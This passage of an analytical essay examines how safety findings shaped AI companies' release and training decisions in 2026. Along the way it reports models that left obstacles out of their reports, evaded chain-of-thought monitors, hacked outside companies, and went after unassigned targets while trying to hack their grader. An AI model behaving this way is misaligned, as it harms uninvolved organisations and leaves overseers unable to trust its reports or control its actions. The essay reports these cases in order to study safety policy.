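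This is the clearest case of a safety test stopping a release, since OpenAI had a date in mind before it announced the problem. But the faults would also have hurt sales, because customers who ask an agent to update a database want to know whether it did so and don't want it to touch anything else. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and its own developer conference was due to open. A show of caution was useful then, and a badly behaved model would have been embarrassing.

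The decision may also have cost OpenAI fairly little. OpenAI said it would concentrate on future models, which it expected to be more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, OpenAI went 17 to 47 days without a new flagship. The loss may have been smaller than that suggests, because dropping one model could have freed staff and computing power to finish the next.

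GPT-6.2 was not clearly safer than earlier models. In system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI had improved on the model it dropped.

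GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. If a model misbehaves as often as its predecessor but can do more, the expected cost of misalignment rises unless better safeguards compensate. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz thinks that similar test scores mean the company is falling behind, because tests become more misleading and the task harder as models improve. The sequence is consistent with risk compensation, but equally consistent with OpenAI improving its safeguards to keep up with a more powerful system it would have released anyway.

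OpenAI acknowledged in a December post that passing fixed safety tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations after release, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). The company recommends also monitoring real use and having AI agents search for misbehaviour, although such searches can't show how often a problem occurs in practice. In one of its studies, models that paid more attention to how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so artificial tests can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

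### Anthropic and Meta hold back

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards.

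The testing itself caused the harm in this case. An evaluation that gives a model hacking tools and, by mistake, an internet connection can harm people uninvolved in the test. Halting the evaluations removes that danger, but it also stops developers from gathering evidence about how dangerous the model is. A developer that keeps building during the halt must then base its release decision on an older estimate of π.

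Meta had a similar accident. A configuration error in a test run by the security company Irregular gave Meta's Muse model internet access, and the model hacked another company. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On this view, each company can hold back an unready product without an agreement with its rivals.

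Anthropic's decision in November is different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying the company decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. It therefore delayed pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic raised the standard that its risk estimate had to meet, so the estimate itself may not have changed.

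The company took other steps that slowed it down. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it moved more than 100 employees from capability work to alignment and safety, and it now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next model's capabilities. The wait slightly slows recursive self-improvement.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it, and OpenAI's 11-day pause was about an eighth. But METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work, but even a company that stopped completely for six weeks would be back on its old schedule six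 weeks after resuming if it then worked at twice its old pace.

Anthropic had raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news could have moved the price, but a reputation for caution may be valuable to a company that has just gone public. If so, a higher V would offset part of the cost of waiting.

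### Decisions that depend on rivals

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, makes a pause depend on having a significant lead over competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new rule, Anthropic could continue development when a rival is close behind, despite a test result alarming enough that it could have paused with a large lead.

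The leader in Armstrong's race behaves similarly, because its safety level depends on the size of its lead. The rule also reflects Tan's point that waiting doesn't prevent a catastrophe if a rival deploys anyway. But a promise to pause when far ahead gives rivals no reason to slow down. If Anthropic promised instead to pause whenever its rivals did, each rival would expect Anthropic to match its restraint, and that expectation sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The November delay seems to go further than the policy requires, unless Anthropic counts a lead of a few months as significant.

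In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for the whole industry to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had assigned to them and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

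Amodei saw little sense in the pause that people proposed in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He thinks current models offer so much to study that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on safety research having become more productive. It agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favours pacing, but conflicts with Gan's calibration, in which more productive safety research leads labs to speed up a little.

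He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, limits on speed agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators but did not promise then to slow down alone. A player in a coordination game who would match others' restraint but fears going first might do the same.

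Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, which required nothing of them. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, a step meant to let rivals trust each other. By December both companies had let some in, but Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither had given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect from rivals.

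In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) interprets the essay commercially. When Amodei wrote it, Anthropic was leading the race, had managed two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that bound everyone would tend to preserve its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Fudenberg and Koh note a related warning from critics that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Either a sincere leader or a self-interested one could have published the essay. The delay in November is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic slowed down without waiting for anyone else.

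Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes another way for safety work to influence rivals. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, safety work makes hiring easier, which lowers the safety tax for any company that copies the work. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He has an obvious interest in believing that the benefit outweighs the speedup.

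More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. These would presumably include ways to check whether a rival has slowed down. In the RAND model, research on such tools would raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back, even though it would not make any system safer. Unlike ordinary safety research, it could therefore strengthen mutual restraint without the risk of making rushing more attractive.

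Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. It includes no penalties. Gan argues that its audits could reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but that each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord did not require OpenAI to delay GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released seven weeks after signing.

Amodei now wants legislation. His November proposals include a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model can help develop its successor, and would let regulators block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. A law that bound every American developer would remove the fear that a domestic competitor will go ahead, but not the fear that China will. Amodei gives China as one reason he opposes a complete pause. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)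 consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Some developers may respond to bad safety evidence by using a model internally and never releasing it. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models in the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. Neither had announced either step for its whole next generation of models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

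A withheld model can still be valuable. A mathematician used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. A developer can also use such a model to build better ones. As an invented example, if a model would be worth 100 on the market and 60 through internal use alone, withholding it costs the developer only 40.

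Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk, and the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A cancelled release is also weak evidence that a developer has slowed its capability research. Pauses in training and internal use are stronger evidence because they interrupt the work that creates the next model.

### Evidence from simulated races

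Simulations let researchers watch several groups make such decisions under the same rules. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played over four years. Teams act as governments and technology companies and choose what to do as AI becomes more powerful. The facilitators often saw races destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but also tested their robustness. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

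The last of these observations somewhat resembles what happened in the summer of 2026, when a single attack prompted pauses, essays and an accord. But the analysis is based on the experience of the games' facilitators, who did not set out to test the effect of safety research. The designers decided how AI would progress and what could go wrong, and players had no real money or careers at stake. A better test of that effect would give half the groups a safety breakthrough early in the game and compare when the two halves deployed. The race experiment described in the introduction was more controlled but had a much simpler setting.

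### What the cases can show

We can't observe what a developer would have done without the research. When a company cancels a release, the date it had planned is a partial substitute. For example, we know that GPT-6.1 Astra missed October and that Anthropic moved its training from November to January. A release that safety work made possible has no equivalent date. Without its new test, OpenAI might have launched Astra in September, in December, or not at all.

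A count of public cases will overstate how much safety research delays releases relative to how much it enables them. Companies announce safety delays, and reporters cover them. But when research leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, that research appears as a good score in a system card, which is easy to overlook.

Companies also choose what to disclose. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. If a developer found something worrying and released its model anyway, outsiders might never learn about the finding.

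OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so they had somewhat similar evidence at about the same time. OpenAI paused its frontier training, Anthropic paused some evaluations and training environments, and Meta delayed a model. These differences suggest that the evidence alone did not determine the response. But the incidents also differed in severity and the companies in competitive position, and four companies are too few to separate these influences.

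Developers could make future cases much more informative by recording, before a safety test, when they intend to release the model and which results would make them change that date. An embedded evaluator could hold the record until after the decision. The record would then show whether the developer released the model despite a failed test or brought the release forward because of a good result.
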